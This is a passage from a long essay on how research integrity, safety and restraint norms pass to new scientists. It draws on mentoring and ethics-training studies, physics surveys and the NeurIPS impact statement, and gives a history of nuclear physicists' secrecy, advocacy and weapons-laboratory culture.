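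Smaller studies give some idea of how supervisors influence students. *The mentor's role in fostering research integrity standards among new generations*, a review of 35 empirical studies, found that students learn from explicit instruction and from watching what their supervisor does. It also cites a finding that mentors are often more comfortable modelling expertise than ethical behaviour. In *Stakeholders' perspectives on research integrity training practices*, a focus-group study, one participant described the junior researcher's reasoning as "my supervisor does this, why I should not do this also". Many of these studies collected opinions, so they are better evidence that people believe supervisors influence students than of how strong that influence is.

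A survey of American doctoral fellows suggests that researchers are less sure they would refuse to commit misconduct when a supervisor pressures them. *NSF Fellows' perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity* (Roy and Edwards, 2023) surveyed 244 current and former holders of a prestigious fellowship in computer science and civil engineering, all of whom had received formal ethics training. When asked whether they would fabricate or falsify data to win funding or a prominent publication, 89% said no and one person said yes. When asked whether they would engage in misconduct if their adviser pressured them, only 57% said no, while 7% said yes and 36% didn't know. The second question gave milder examples, such as throwing out "bad data", which explains some of the difference. Still, over two fifths of these trained and successful researchers didn't say they would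 refuse, even though they were answering anonymously.

### What American funders require

Courses are supposed to make newcomers less dependent on the supervisor they happen to get. NIH's *Update on the Requirement for Instruction in the Responsible Conduct of Research* (2009) requires people on training grants, fellowships, career awards and similar schemes to receive instruction at least once at each career stage and at least every four years. Acceptable programmes generally involve at least eight hours of contact with teaching staff, and online courses alone don't normally count.

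Reviewers rate each applicant's teaching plan as acceptable or unacceptable, and NIH withholds the money until the applicant fixes an unacceptable plan. Institutions have to keep attendance records but don't have to submit them, and nobody at NIH checks what the students learned.

NIH's *FY 2022 Updated Guidance* (2022) lists eleven topics for these courses. One topic combines "safe laboratory practices" with the rules on human and animal subjects, and the last is the effects of research on society. If a course divided the minimum eight hours evenly, each topic would get about 44 minutes. The list doesn't include the question of whether to do or publish a dangerous experiment, although a teacher could raise it under the last topic. Working-practice and public-duty norms thus have a small place in the official curriculum, while whether students learn restraint norms depends on the teacher.

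The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other academic science in the United States, took a looser approach. A 2007 law required institutions seeking its grants to have a plan for training students and postdoctoral researchers in responsible conduct of research. Phillips and Plemmons (2025), in *Effective and Meaningful Responsible Conduct of Research Instruction and Institutional Plans*, report that the NSF deliberately set no rules on content, format or frequency because it believed researchers knew best what their students needed. Five years after the requirement took effect, Phillips and others examined the plans of the most research-intensive universities. In 82% of them, a student could satisfy the plan with a single online programme with no instructor.

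The NSF's inspector general found much the same in 2017 after reviewing 53 institutions. Administrators mainly chose online courses because they were convenient to provide and to track. Trainees complained that the material was mostly common sense and that they couldn't ask questions. Universities apparently choose the training that is easiest to document when a funder demands a plan but doesn't say what good teaching is.

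NSF has since extended the requirement to faculty and other senior staff, for proposals submitted from 31 July 2023, according to NC State's *NSF Expands Requirements for Responsible Conduct of Research Training*. The training must now include mentoring, which is a sensible response to the evidence on supervisors if the course is more than another online module. From October 2025, according to UCCS's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Implementation of the American Competes Act Requirements* (2025), it must also cover research security threats and export controls, so courses have to divide their time between mentoring and legal compliance.

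### Whether courses change anything

Anderson found that ethics training was associated with more misbehaviour over data, though among mid-career scientists it was associated with less. The finding caused some alarm, and LabOnline reported it under a headline claiming that lecturing causes misconduct, which the survey can't show. Courses may teach people how to manipulate data, as LabOnline suggests, but they may also teach people to recognise and admit what they have done.

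Reviews of better-controlled studies are only mildly encouraging. The National Academies cite one reviewer who found weak positive effects and another who called the evidence on ethical decision-making equivocal at best. They also describe a study in which some courses did harm, particularly when students came to believe that other researchers were unethical and that ethical decisions could derail a career. This is a problem for teaching safety norms, because an honest course on restraint would have to tell students that holding back can put them at a disadvantage, and that might lead some of them to avoid the subject.

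Active discussion generally works better than lectures. In *A classroom exercise for improving mentor/mentee relationships*, Klitzman (2025) writes that students in compulsory courses are commonly bored and tend to dismiss the material as obvious. Klitzman instead has small groups list what good and bad mentors they have known did, then do the same for mentees. Participants say the exercise helps, but the paper is a commentary and doesn't measure any effect on conduct.

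Defenders of training mostly accept these criticisms. Anderson told LabOnline that training was useful but needed to be taught better. The National Academies argue that courses should work alongside changes to the research environment, and that nobody should expect courses alone to prevent misconduct. Phillips and Plemmons think online modules can supply basic information if students also discuss real cases, preferably with their own supervisors present. This last suggestion is attractive because a supervisor who takes part can show students that the norm is meant to apply in their own laboratory as well as in the classroom.

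*Research Integrity Among PhD Students at the Faculty of Medicine*, a comparison of three Scandinavian universities, concludes that training is necessary but insufficient, and suggests that strong role models may weaken its effect. In Roy and Edwards's survey of NSF fellows, 55% said that compulsory ethics training had left them unprepared for ethical problems. About 89% felt strongly about doing the right thing even if it hurt their careers, but only 31% said they would report a researcher they suspected of misconduct.

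### Physics before and after compulsory training

The American Physical Society (APS), the main US association of physicists, surveyed its youngest members in 2003 and again in 2020. The requirement for courses began between the two surveys, so comparing them is close to a before-and-after test. The APS commissioned the first survey after investigators exposed two notorious cases of invented data in 2002. That survey covered data, authorship and the treatment of colleagues, but not the duties towards the public that physicists' campaigning organisations have taken up.

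*Ethics in physics* (Houle, Kirby and Marder, 2023) compares 748 survey replies from 2003 with 1,390 from 2020. Many of the questions were identical in both years. The two right-hand columns in the table below are calculated from the response rates, as explained after the table.

| | 2003 | 2020 | 2003, share of all those invited | 2020, share of all those invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never had formal ethics training | 61% | under 5% | | |
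| Had read their institution's misconduct policy | 22% | 71% | | |
| Had felt pressure to break ethical standards | 7.7% | 12.5% | at least 4% | at least 4% |
| Had seen or known of any violation | 39% | 26% | at least 20% | at least 8% |
| Had seen data falsified | 3.9% | 7.3% | at least 2% | at least 2% |

Training became nearly universal, but more young physicists felt pressure to break the rules, and nearly twice as many had seen someone falsify data. With samples of this size, chance is unlikely to explain either increase, but the samples also differ in other ways.

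The 2003 survey went to people within three years of their doctorate and the 2020 survey to people within five, so the later group had more time to see something go wrong. If a doctorate takes about six years, the average respondent had roughly eight and a half years of experience in 2020, up from seven and a half in 2003. The extra year would raise 3.9% to about 4.4%, well short of 7.3%.

The response rate is a more serious problem. Nearly half of those invited replied in 2003, compared with about 30% in 2020, and people who have seen misconduct probably have more reason to answer a questionnaire about it. In the extreme case where nobody who ignored the survey had anything to report, about 2% of all the young physicists invited would have seen falsification and about 4% would have felt pressure in both years, with no increase in either. (Houle and colleagues make a similar minimum estimate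 for physical harassment in the 2020 survey.) The true figures presumably lie between these minimums and the rates among respondents, so it is uncertain from the surveys whether falsification became more common, though there is no sign that it became rarer.

The fall in the share of people reporting any violation is better supported, because adjusting for non-response makes it larger. But those who did report violations in 2020 reported more of them than before, and rates in many individual categories hardly changed. Training may also have changed what people count as a violation. If a supervisor drops an inconvenient measurement, a trained student might call it falsification when an untrained one would not. Better recognition could therefore explain some of the increase in reported falsification, but not why fewer people reported any violation.

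It is also unclear what counted as training. *The ethics perspective of physics department chairs* (Marder, Houle and Kirby, 2024) reports that 40% of the early-career respondents in 2020 said they got their training through their research group, so it came partly from their supervisors. Some of the pressure to act unethically also came from supervisors. One respondent described an adviser who demanded unethical things and punished a refusal.

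The APS also surveyed 2,829 graduate students in 2020. Of these, 19% had seen a violation and 9% had felt pressure, both lower shares than among the early-career physicists. The students had spent less time in research, and Houle and colleagues add that some may not have felt safe enough to complain even anonymously.

### What department chairs see

Only a quarter of department chairs answered the society's questions in 2003, according to Kirby and Houle in Physics Today (2004). About 10% of those chairs knew of an ethics violation in their department in the previous ten years, although 39% of junior physicists had come across one somewhere. The response was far better in March 2020, when 622 of 766 departments replied. Two thirds of these chairs reported no violations in the past five years, and 45% said their department offered no ethics training.

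The chairs' and early-career respondents' accounts may both be accurate. A chair who thinks of training as a departmental course won't count a discussion at a group meeting. Chairs also know only about the cases that reach them. Institutions received reports of 131 of the 527 violations that early-career respondents described. Among those who had witnessed a violation, 62% hadn't known where to report it, and others feared for their careers. Marder and colleagues estimate that if everyone had answered the survey, young physicists would have accounted for about 500 reports, close to the 600 or so that the chairs remembered.

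Eighty-five percent of the chairs believed that most of their faculty understood ethical behaviour in science, but only 40% believed the same of their graduate students. If the chairs are right, the older generation has a norm that it isn't passing on. The juniors' comments suggest a different problem, since several juniors wanted training for the faculty.

Supervisors also solved problems. Respondents thought that 60 of the 527 cases had ended well, and they explained how in 15 of them. In 12 of those 15, a group leader or doctoral adviser had taken charge. The sample is small, but it suggests that a reporting office can't replace a supervisor whom students trust.

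### Safety at the bench

In laboratory safety, people at different levels also describe the same workplace differently. In the 2012 survey that followed Sheri Sangji's death, 86% of respondents thought their laboratories were safe, yet just under half had been injured at work. Senior researchers reported less lone working than junior researchers did. Like the physics chairs, they were responsible for setting the standard and had a more favourable view of how well others were keeping it.

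In 2016 Schröder and colleagues compared researchers in universities, government and industry, and found that the academics wore protective equipment less consistently. University and industrial chemists train in the same university departments, so differences in education probably don't fully explain the gap. An industrial manager is usually answerable for injuries and can discipline people, while a professor may be elsewhere when the work is done and may have tenure. Company employees might also be more reluctant to admit lapses, which would exaggerate the gap.

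These surveys provide little evidence about the most dangerous work, for which universities require more than a safety course. Virologists, for example, train under supervision before they work in a high-containment laboratory. For ordinary laboratories, the evidence favours having supervisors who are present and follow the rules themselves, and someone with the power to intervene when supervisors don't.

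### Codes of conduct

In 1987 the APS described itself as "one of the few professional societies" that had not needed a formal code of ethics. It updated its existing statements after the scandals of 2002, and in 2019 it adopted a long set of guidelines that treats harassment as an ethical violation. The proportion of early-career members who had read the society's guidance was about the same in 2020 as in 2003, while the proportion who had read their own institution's misconduct policy more than tripled. Unlike a university, which can make reading its policy a condition of the job, a society can do little more than publish its code.

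Even careful reading of a code of ethics may have little effect on decisions. In 2018, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios that posed ethical problems in software work. They told some participants to consider the ACM code when deciding, and observed no effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

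With 168 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect. It also tested only a single exposure, and participants who already knew the respectable answer had little room to improve. Defenders of codes can reasonably reply that codes work in other ways. An engineer can cite one to show that an objection to a manager's plan is more than a personal opinion, and a committee needs a written standard before it can punish anyone. The APS has used its guidelines in this second way, setting up a process to revoke honours from physicists after an institution has found them guilty of serious violations. The experiment is good evidence against handing out a code as a method of teaching, but much weaker evidence about codes that are enforced.

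A professional body's power to enforce its code depends on what it controls. American states license engineers who offer services to the public. After two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible, so they could no longer practise there. The ACM, the APS and the cryptographers' association can expel members but cannot stop them from working in their fields. An American licensing examination for software engineers started in 2013 but ended in 2019 because hardly anyone took it.

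Licensing wouldn't transfer easily to research. It suits working-practice norms better than restraint norms. A board can judge whether an engineer checked a steel connection properly, because the profession agrees on what a proper check is. It would have much more trouble judging whether a biologist should have declined an experiment that respected colleagues disagree about.

### The NeurIPS impact statement

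Journals and conferences have a different kind of power, because researchers need to publish. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, including its ethical aspects and possible harms to society. Thousands of researchers, many of them students, had to write about a subject their training may never have covered.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos analysed 300 of these statements in 2021. Authors wrote about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and some recommended ways to reduce the harm. Their detail and certainty varied widely. In 2022 Ashurst and colleagues published a collection of the statements from all the accepted papers and examined how willing authors were to discuss harms alongside benefits. Authors who want a paper accepted have a reason to say little about its dangers. Ashurst and colleagues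 concluded that such a requirement needs clear guidance and the right incentives.

By then NeurIPS had already dropped the separate statement. Since 2021 it has used a checklist that covers societal impact along with matters such as reproducibility and statistics. In the 2025 version, authors state whether the paper discusses positive and negative impacts, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable" with a short justification. Another question covers the safeguards they have put in place before releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The conference rejects papers without a checklist, but a justified "no" is acceptable.

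Every newcomer who submits a paper sees the checklist, including those whose supervisors never mention misuse, and its question about safeguards introduces a norm of restraint into a routine part of publishing. But authors can easily give a perfunctory answer, much as researchers could in the online courses. They also answer late, when they have finished the research and are trying to meet a deadline. The published statements show what authors were prepared to write at that point, but not whether anyone chose a different project or kept a model private because they knew the question was coming.

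## Physics: organisations founded by the atomic scientists and their successors

In 1939, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wanted colleagues to consider the dangers of their results before publishing them. He and a few friends tried to persuade nuclear physicists outside the dictatorships to withhold results on uranium. They eventually succeeded, but the norm of withholding dangerous results didn't outlast the wartime emergency. After 1945, physicists founded organisations based on a duty to warn the public, while the laboratories that continued to design bombs taught their recruits that deterrence was the responsible way to prevent a war.

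### Withholding results on fission

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the episode from letters, telegrams and interviews. Szilard had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, and in 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought the kind of chain reaction he then had in mind would not work, and they were right. They also found secrecy alien to science.

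News of fission reached New York in January 1939. A neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and if the split releases enough new neutrons, they can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming that a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

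By mid-March, Columbia physicists and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had both found that fission releases neutrons. Fermi believed that scientific morality required publication, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay Columbia's papers. Then Joliot's paper appeared in *Nature*. Szilard's friends cabled Paris to propose that physicists still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a competing group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers.

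Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group seemed to be promoting. His group might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power if others published first, and a mistaken news release had led the group to think that Americans had already announced the main result. In April, Joliot and his colleagues published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Joliot faced much the same problem as the players in Weber's game, because holding back made sense only if he could trust every other laboratory to hold back too.

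Szilard kept trying to limit publication. In February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, and he later persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard knew this was a lot to ask of a beginner, and he told the government's uranium committee that physicists who hadn't yet made a name for themselves deserved compensation, perhaps a salary supplement, for not publishing. The committee left the whole matter to the physicists.

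Fermi and Anderson then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but kept it secret after a senior colleague, George Pegram, made the same request. Later that year German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

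American physicists finally agreed on a general system for withholding sensitive fission papers in the summer of 1940. In June two Berkeley researchers published a step towards making plutonium without realising it was relevant to bombs, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already writing to journal editors on behalf of a National Research Council committee. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official wartime history, dates Breit's proposal to April. Editors would send papers on fission to Breit's committee, which would circulate the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. The committee planned to publish these papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement.

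Physicists still disliked secrecy. The Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now almost on a war footing. The system no longer depended on laboratories trusting one another, because nearly every important American physics paper passed through a few editors' offices. Even Szilard and Edward Teller, who had pushed for secrecy, later argued for open publication. The next cohort of physicists therefore learned secrecy mainly as a government rule.

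### From the Franck Report to a federation

The public-duty norm took shape inside the bomb project. Scientists at the University of Chicago's laboratory had largely solved their main problems before the war ended and had time to discuss what would come next, according to CERN Courier. In a report in spring 1945, a group there led by James Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan, or at least to consult its allies first, including the Soviet Union. In a passage quoted in *Once More Into the Breach* (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021), the group claimed no authority on politics but felt a duty to speak because its members were among the few citizens who knew of a danger to the whole world.

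The government used the bomb anyway, and after Hiroshima everyone knew of the danger. Physicists could still explain what the weapons did and check officials' technical claims, but the original reason for their special duty weakened with each cohort. Mian and colleagues admit that anyone can understand what thousands of warheads could do, and that today's physicists didn't invent the bomb. They still think physicists have inherited "a special credibility and responsibility", perhaps more than physicists deserve. A young physicist may reasonably ask why a physics degree should carry that responsibility.

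In autumn 1945 researchers formed associations at Chicago, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and other project sites, and these soon combined into the Federation of American Scientists. The Chicago group started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December. Recruiting was easy while the people who had built the bomb still worked in a few places. It must have become harder once they dispersed to universities and taught students who had no memory of the project.

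The related Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists shows how a campaign can depend on its founders. Albert Einstein announced the committee in 1946. It had eleven members and hoped to raise a million dollars for public education. It published leaflets, arranged radio talks and supported films, but disbanded in 1951. The federation and the *Bulletin* survived, and both now offer opportunities to beginners. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Voices on Nuclear Weapons Fellowship* describes the federation's one-year programme for newcomers to nuclear policy. One fellow's project was about the Manhattan Project scientists' early belief that the world had to unite or perish. The *Bulletin* publishes articles by young authors, which lets them become known in the field without a government post.

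### Pugwash and the use of famous names

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat presented the Russell–Einstein Manifesto to reporters in London. It warned that nuclear war could end human life. Eleven people signed it, nine of them Nobel laureates. The signatories included Joliot, who had refused to keep fission secret but was willing to warn the public about its use. Rogaway (2015), in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, retells the story of the manifesto to persuade fellow cryptographers to take up public causes.

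The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, first held in 1957 in the Canadian village of that name. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War came by invitation and talked in private, which suited a group that wanted governments to listen. Rotblat and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The invitation system was a poor way to recruit beginners, since invitations generally went to people who already had influence. American students formed their own organisation, Student Pugwash USA, in 1979.

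In the mid-1980s, American and Soviet scientists showed that they could monitor a Soviet pause in nuclear testing from inside the Soviet Union. According to Mian and colleagues, this revived interest in the US Congress in a test ban. Three physicists who worked on disarmament in that period recall it in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* (Physics Today, 2026). Such memoirs let retired researchers reach people they never taught, though mostly those already interested in the subject.

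### Students, boycotts and a professional study

The Union of Concerned Scientists had younger supporters from the start. Students and faculty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) formed it in 1969, the year organisers coordinated a work stoppage there with 30 other universities. The founders wanted research to serve human needs instead of the military. Around then, the Army proposed putting nuclear-armed missile interceptors in American suburbs. Residents objected, and physicists explained to Congress how Soviet missiles could blind and overwhelm the system. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences in 1972.

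In the 1980s, scientists organised against President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for missile defences based partly in space. By May 1986 about 6,500 university scientists had pledged not to seek or accept SDI money. The pledge was a restraint norm, and a physicist who needed a grant could lose a good deal by keeping it. Many other signatories gave up nothing because they would never have been offered SDI funds, so the total is weak evidence of how many would have made a real sacrifice. The campaign produced at least two successors. Lisbeth Gronlund, then a graduate student, and David Wright, another young physicist, helped organise the boycott and later directed the Union of Concerned Scientists' work on global security.

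The American Physical Society (APS) took a less confrontational approach by asking a panel of experts to assess lasers and particle beams as weapons against missiles. The panel reported in 1987 that it would take at least another decade of research to learn whether they could work. Rogaway notes that many physicists supported the Strategic Defense Initiative and thought the study too negative or too political. Students can't join a study like this as they could an organisation, but it can show them that publicly criticising a government's technical claims is a normal part of a physicist's work. The society's later ethics surveys don't show how many young members accepted that lesson.

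These campaigns grew when the public was already worried, first about fallout, then about missile interceptors in the suburbs and then about Reagan's arms build-up. Mian and colleagues write that many activist scientists stopped working on the issue of nuclear weapons when public concern faded after the Cold War, leaving "a few stalwarts". The organisations seem to have recruited in waves and kept enough experts between waves to start again, but they didn't make public duty something that physicists routinely learn.

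### How weapons laboratories trained newcomers

The laboratories recruited every year, whether or not the public was paying attention. The government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952 under Herbert York, who was 32. It had 300 staff by the end of that year and 3,100 within five years.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson moved to Livermore in 1987 to find out how newcomers came to see weapons design as responsible work. He had campaigned against nuclear weapons, and the laboratory's guards let him no further than the cafeteria, so he interviewed designers at home, shared houses with laboratory employees, went to their churches and played on their sports teams. In *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists*, he reports that more of the designers were liberal than conservative, and that some had protested against the Vietnam War. When explaining why they had joined,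 they mentioned the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork and the excellent equipment, and rarely a wish to design bombs. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* adds that many wanted to avoid low university pay, constant grant applications and the competition for tenure.

Most of the weapons scientists believed that nobody would ever use nuclear weapons, because their purpose was to deter a war. One told Gusterson that he could never work on conventional weapons because that would be immoral. He thought that a nuclear warhead, unlike napalm, would never hurt anyone. Physicists who campaigned for disarmament also wanted to prevent nuclear war, so the two traditions disagreed mainly about whether deterrence works, and for how long.

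Newcomers learned this outlook largely through nuclear tests. Gusterson told the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott in 2008 that young designers served as apprentices until they got a test of their own. Designers competed to have their ideas chosen, and the few who succeeded might work 70 or 80 hours a week before the test, alongside chemists, engineers and machinists. By the late 1980s the laboratories were running about 18 tests a year, each costing up to $50 million. Working on a test gave a young designer skill, status and close colleagues. Gusterson's book *Nuclear Rites*, reviewed in MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), treats the tests as rites of passage that also taught people to see the weapons as controllable.

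Secrecy separated newcomers from outsiders who might have disagreed. In extracts in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Working with Secrets*, Gusterson argues that security checks and the daily handling of secrets encouraged loyalty and made scientists feel part of an isolated elite. The same page quotes Debra Rosenthal, who interviewed staff at two weapons laboratories in New Mexico. They couldn't list classified projects on a public CV, and one told her that the longer people stayed in weapons work, the harder it was to leave. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, chose these passages, but MIT News also reports the difficulty with CVs.

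Rosenthal found that weapons scientists never discussed the ethics of their work. Gusterson found that many weapons designers did think about ethics in private, but the laboratory gave them no place to do so together. When he asked them about it, one after another told him he was lucky to be talking to them, because they thought about ethics and their colleagues didn't. Someone who believes that no colleague has doubts will expect disapproval for expressing any, even if many colleagues share them.

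Other employees had never considered the question. A laboratory administrator who resigned and joined the anti-nuclear movement told Gusterson that most people, like him, had needed work and been offered good pay. Gusterson also found designers who didn't know that a treaty in force since 1970 committed the United States to negotiating an end to the arms race. One denied it, and Gusterson posted him a copy of the treaty.

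Gusterson met many of his subjects through colleagues' recommendations, and people comfortable with their work were probably readier to talk. Graduates who rejected a job at Livermore don't appear in his account, so it can't show how much of the shared outlook came from the laboratory's influence and how much from who applied. The designers' politics differed sharply, which makes it less likely that selection explains everything.

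The end of nuclear testing in 1992 removed the main way younger weapons designers learned their work. Livermore's leaders had insisted that they could not guarantee old weapons without tests, and Ray Kidder, a veteran designer, was the only person there who disputed this in public. In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, had the laboratory directors debate the question with Kidder and two outside physicists. Gusterson writes in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It* that one director eventually said the laboratories could manage without tests if they kept the same resources. The government paid for giant lasers, X-ray machines and supercomputers, on which younger designers learned. MIT News reports that the test ban split Livermore by generation, with older scientists still convinced that bombs had to be exploded.

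Within about a decade, Livermore's staff had reversed their view of whether testing was essential, but they still believed that their work prevented war. In 2024 *Voices of deterrence*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory magazine article, still made the argument for deterrence that Gusterson heard in the 1980s. The belief in testing changed when the government offered a well-funded alternative, but the belief in deterrence justified the whole institution, and no alternative would have let the staff carry on as before.

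### Three claims about physicists

Rogaway argues that after the war a willingness to "speak truth to power" became a tradition among physicists and still shapes their identity. The campaigns against missile defence support this claim, as does a letter in which Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, urged President Clinton not to develop new nuclear weapons. Rogaway also cites his own campus, the University of California, Davis, where police pepper-sprayed seated student protesters in 2011 and physics was the only department outside the humanities to condemn the chancellor or call for her resignation. However, one department's reaction to a campus scandal is weak evidence about a whole profession.

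Physicists know about the tradition and are often proud of it, but other evidence suggests that only a visible minority act on it. Mian and colleagues, who have reason to hope otherwise, say that most physicists don't consider nuclear weapons a high priority, and that this seems especially true of younger ones. Teller championed both the hydrogen bomb and SDI. Even the critics often depended on the officials they criticised. Matias (2026) reviews Benjamin Wilson's *Strange Stability*, a history in which arms control experts gained money and power by advising the government. Rogaway himself calls the scientist who seriously worries about the social effects of research "nearly a matter of myth".

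Rogaway also says that American companies never had difficulty recruiting or keeping the hundreds of thousands of scientists and engineers who built weapons, either during the Cold War or since. The evidence broadly supports him. Most of the 6,500 signatories of the SDI pledge were university scientists outside that workforce, and even all of them together would have equalled only a few per cent of it. Livermore's staff grew tenfold in five years, and Gusterson reports that the weapons laboratories had roughly as many weapons scientists long after the Cold War as during it.

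The government laboratories did have some difficulty with staffing, however. A press article reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group describes Los Alamos after the end of testing as racing to fill gaps in knowledge and staff. The laboratory brought back a 67-year-old former head of weapons design to teach a three-year course, which admitted about a dozen future designers every two years. These difficulties came from retirements and the loss of tests, with little sign that moral refusal contributed. The pledge could still have mattered by influencing Congress, but it had no realistic chance of leaving the programme without staff, because an employer only needs to find enough people who disagree with a norm of restraint.

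His third claim, that with few exceptions the atomic scientists who worked on disarmament had not built the bomb, is wrong about the founders. The scientists who wrote the Franck Report worked on the bomb project, as did the founders of the federation and, according to Mian and colleagues, almost all the members of Einstein's committee. Rotblat worked at Los Alamos before he left the project. Philip Morrison rode to the first nuclear test with the bomb's plutonium core beside him, and later campaigned for disarmament. Richard Garwin, a younger physicist, contributed to the hydrogen bomb and then became an influential government adviser on arms control (Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel, *Remembering Richard Garwin, physicist and science adviser*, 2025).

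The claim is more accurate for later cohorts, if only because most of them were too young to have built the first bombs. And most people who worked on the bomb never became activists. But the movement began among people who felt responsible for something they had made, and it later had to recruit people without that motive.

Some of those recruits came through personal ties. Morrison, once a student of the wartime Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, supervised the doctorate of Herbert Lin, who went on to work on nuclear policy. *Why Don’t We Take Nuclear Weapons Seriously*, an article reposted by San Onofre Syndrome, describes this line of teachers and students. Frank von Hippel, who faced the laboratory directors alongside Kidder in 1993, is James Franck's grandson. He later co-chaired Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which gives young physicists university posts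 to research arms control, something the campaigning organisations mostly could not offer. The APS recently honoured Alexander Glaser, a later co-director, partly for mentoring many young researchers, according to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Scholars Honored with Prestigious APS Awards*. Judging by the surveys of research integrity, this kind of mentoring would be the preferred way to pass on norms, but it reaches only the few students who find such a supervisor.

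### Recruiting young physicists since 2020

Von Hippel had publicly asked physicists to start educating Congress again. According to Radio Free's *Physicists form a coalition to rein in the nuclear threat* (2023), he got very little response, but a Princeton colleague, Stewart Prager, suggested doing something about it. Princeton University's *Princeton project to build a diverse coalition of physicists to confront nuclear* (2019) announced that the two of them and Zia Mian had won a two-year grant from the APS. The Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction began work in September 2020.

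The coalition sends arms control experts to speak at physics departments and invites the audience to a discussion about joining. By May 2021 its speakers had addressed 60 departments, and more than 400 people had joined. Even if all of them belonged to the APS, they would make up only about 0.7% of its 55,000 members. In autumn 2020 about 250 members of the coalition contacted members of Congress or their staff around 400 times, asking them to support extending the last nuclear arms treaty with Russia and to remove $10 million for possible new nuclear tests. The treaty was extended and the money was removed, though the coalition was one of many groups asking for this.

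By February 2023 speakers had visited about 130 universities. The coalition had also started a one-year fellowship for early-career scientists, with four fellows in its first group. According to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *2023 Next-Generation Fellowship*, each fellow could work with a senior expert on a policy memo, which might become an article in the *Bulletin*. As in the laboratories' old apprenticeship, the newcomer works closely with someone experienced and produces a result that colleagues can see.

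Prager acknowledges in Peace Magazine's *Physicists Against the Bomb* that many physicists think only about their research and have little time for advocacy. Roohi Dalal, a former fellow, sees growing interest among younger scientists in the ethics of military work. They could both be right, since scientists can be interested in these questions and still lack time for advocacy.

In July 2025, 80 years after the first nuclear test, about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago to propose ways of reducing the risk of war. Physics Today's *Nobel laureates issue declaration for the prevention of nuclear war* (2025) credits the idea to the physicists Brian Schmidt, David Gross and Daniel Holz. According to Truthout's *Scientists say public engagement and pressure are key to reducing nuclear risks*, 129 laureates signed the resulting declaration. Russell and Rotblat had used famous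 names in the same way in 1955. Laureates attract reporters, but most are too old to spend the next thirty years building an organisation.

The treaty that the coalition had helped to defend expired in February 2026. Pugwash's *Scientists must step up to avert a nuclear breakout* (2026) reports that its head complained in *Nature* that month about the lack of public discussion of nuclear weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists had already concluded that the trend was "sharply negative". Its *Interdisciplinary Group to Develop New Strategies for Reducing the Nuclear Threat* (2025) announced that the organisation would bring in specialists in psychology and social movements. The organisation seems to have decided that physicists' technical arguments were no longer persuading enough people.

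Beginners can still enter this work. APS News (2026) describes a fellow in Congress who worked on a provision for a study of reusing the plutonium cores of old weapons and helped scientists brief congressional staff on missile defence. *Dylan Spaulding merges science and politics to push for nuclear peace* (Feder, 2026), part of a Physics Today series on what physicists can do, gives another example. But the numbers are small. The Scoville Fellowship is open to recent graduates of any subject, and its *Meet our Fellows* lists three fellows for autumn 2025 and two for spring 2026, each at a different organisation.

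Such programmes now also serve scientists at the weapons laboratories. *Labs Nuclear Scholars Initiative Class of 2025*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes a Livermore physicist who finished her doctorate in 2018 and is learning more about deterrence. The Los Alamos design course took about six people a year, hardly more than the coalition's first group of fellows. But its graduates could expect a career at the laboratory, while arms control fellows must look for another job after a year or less.

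## Recombinant DNA: a voluntary pause turned into grant conditions and local committees

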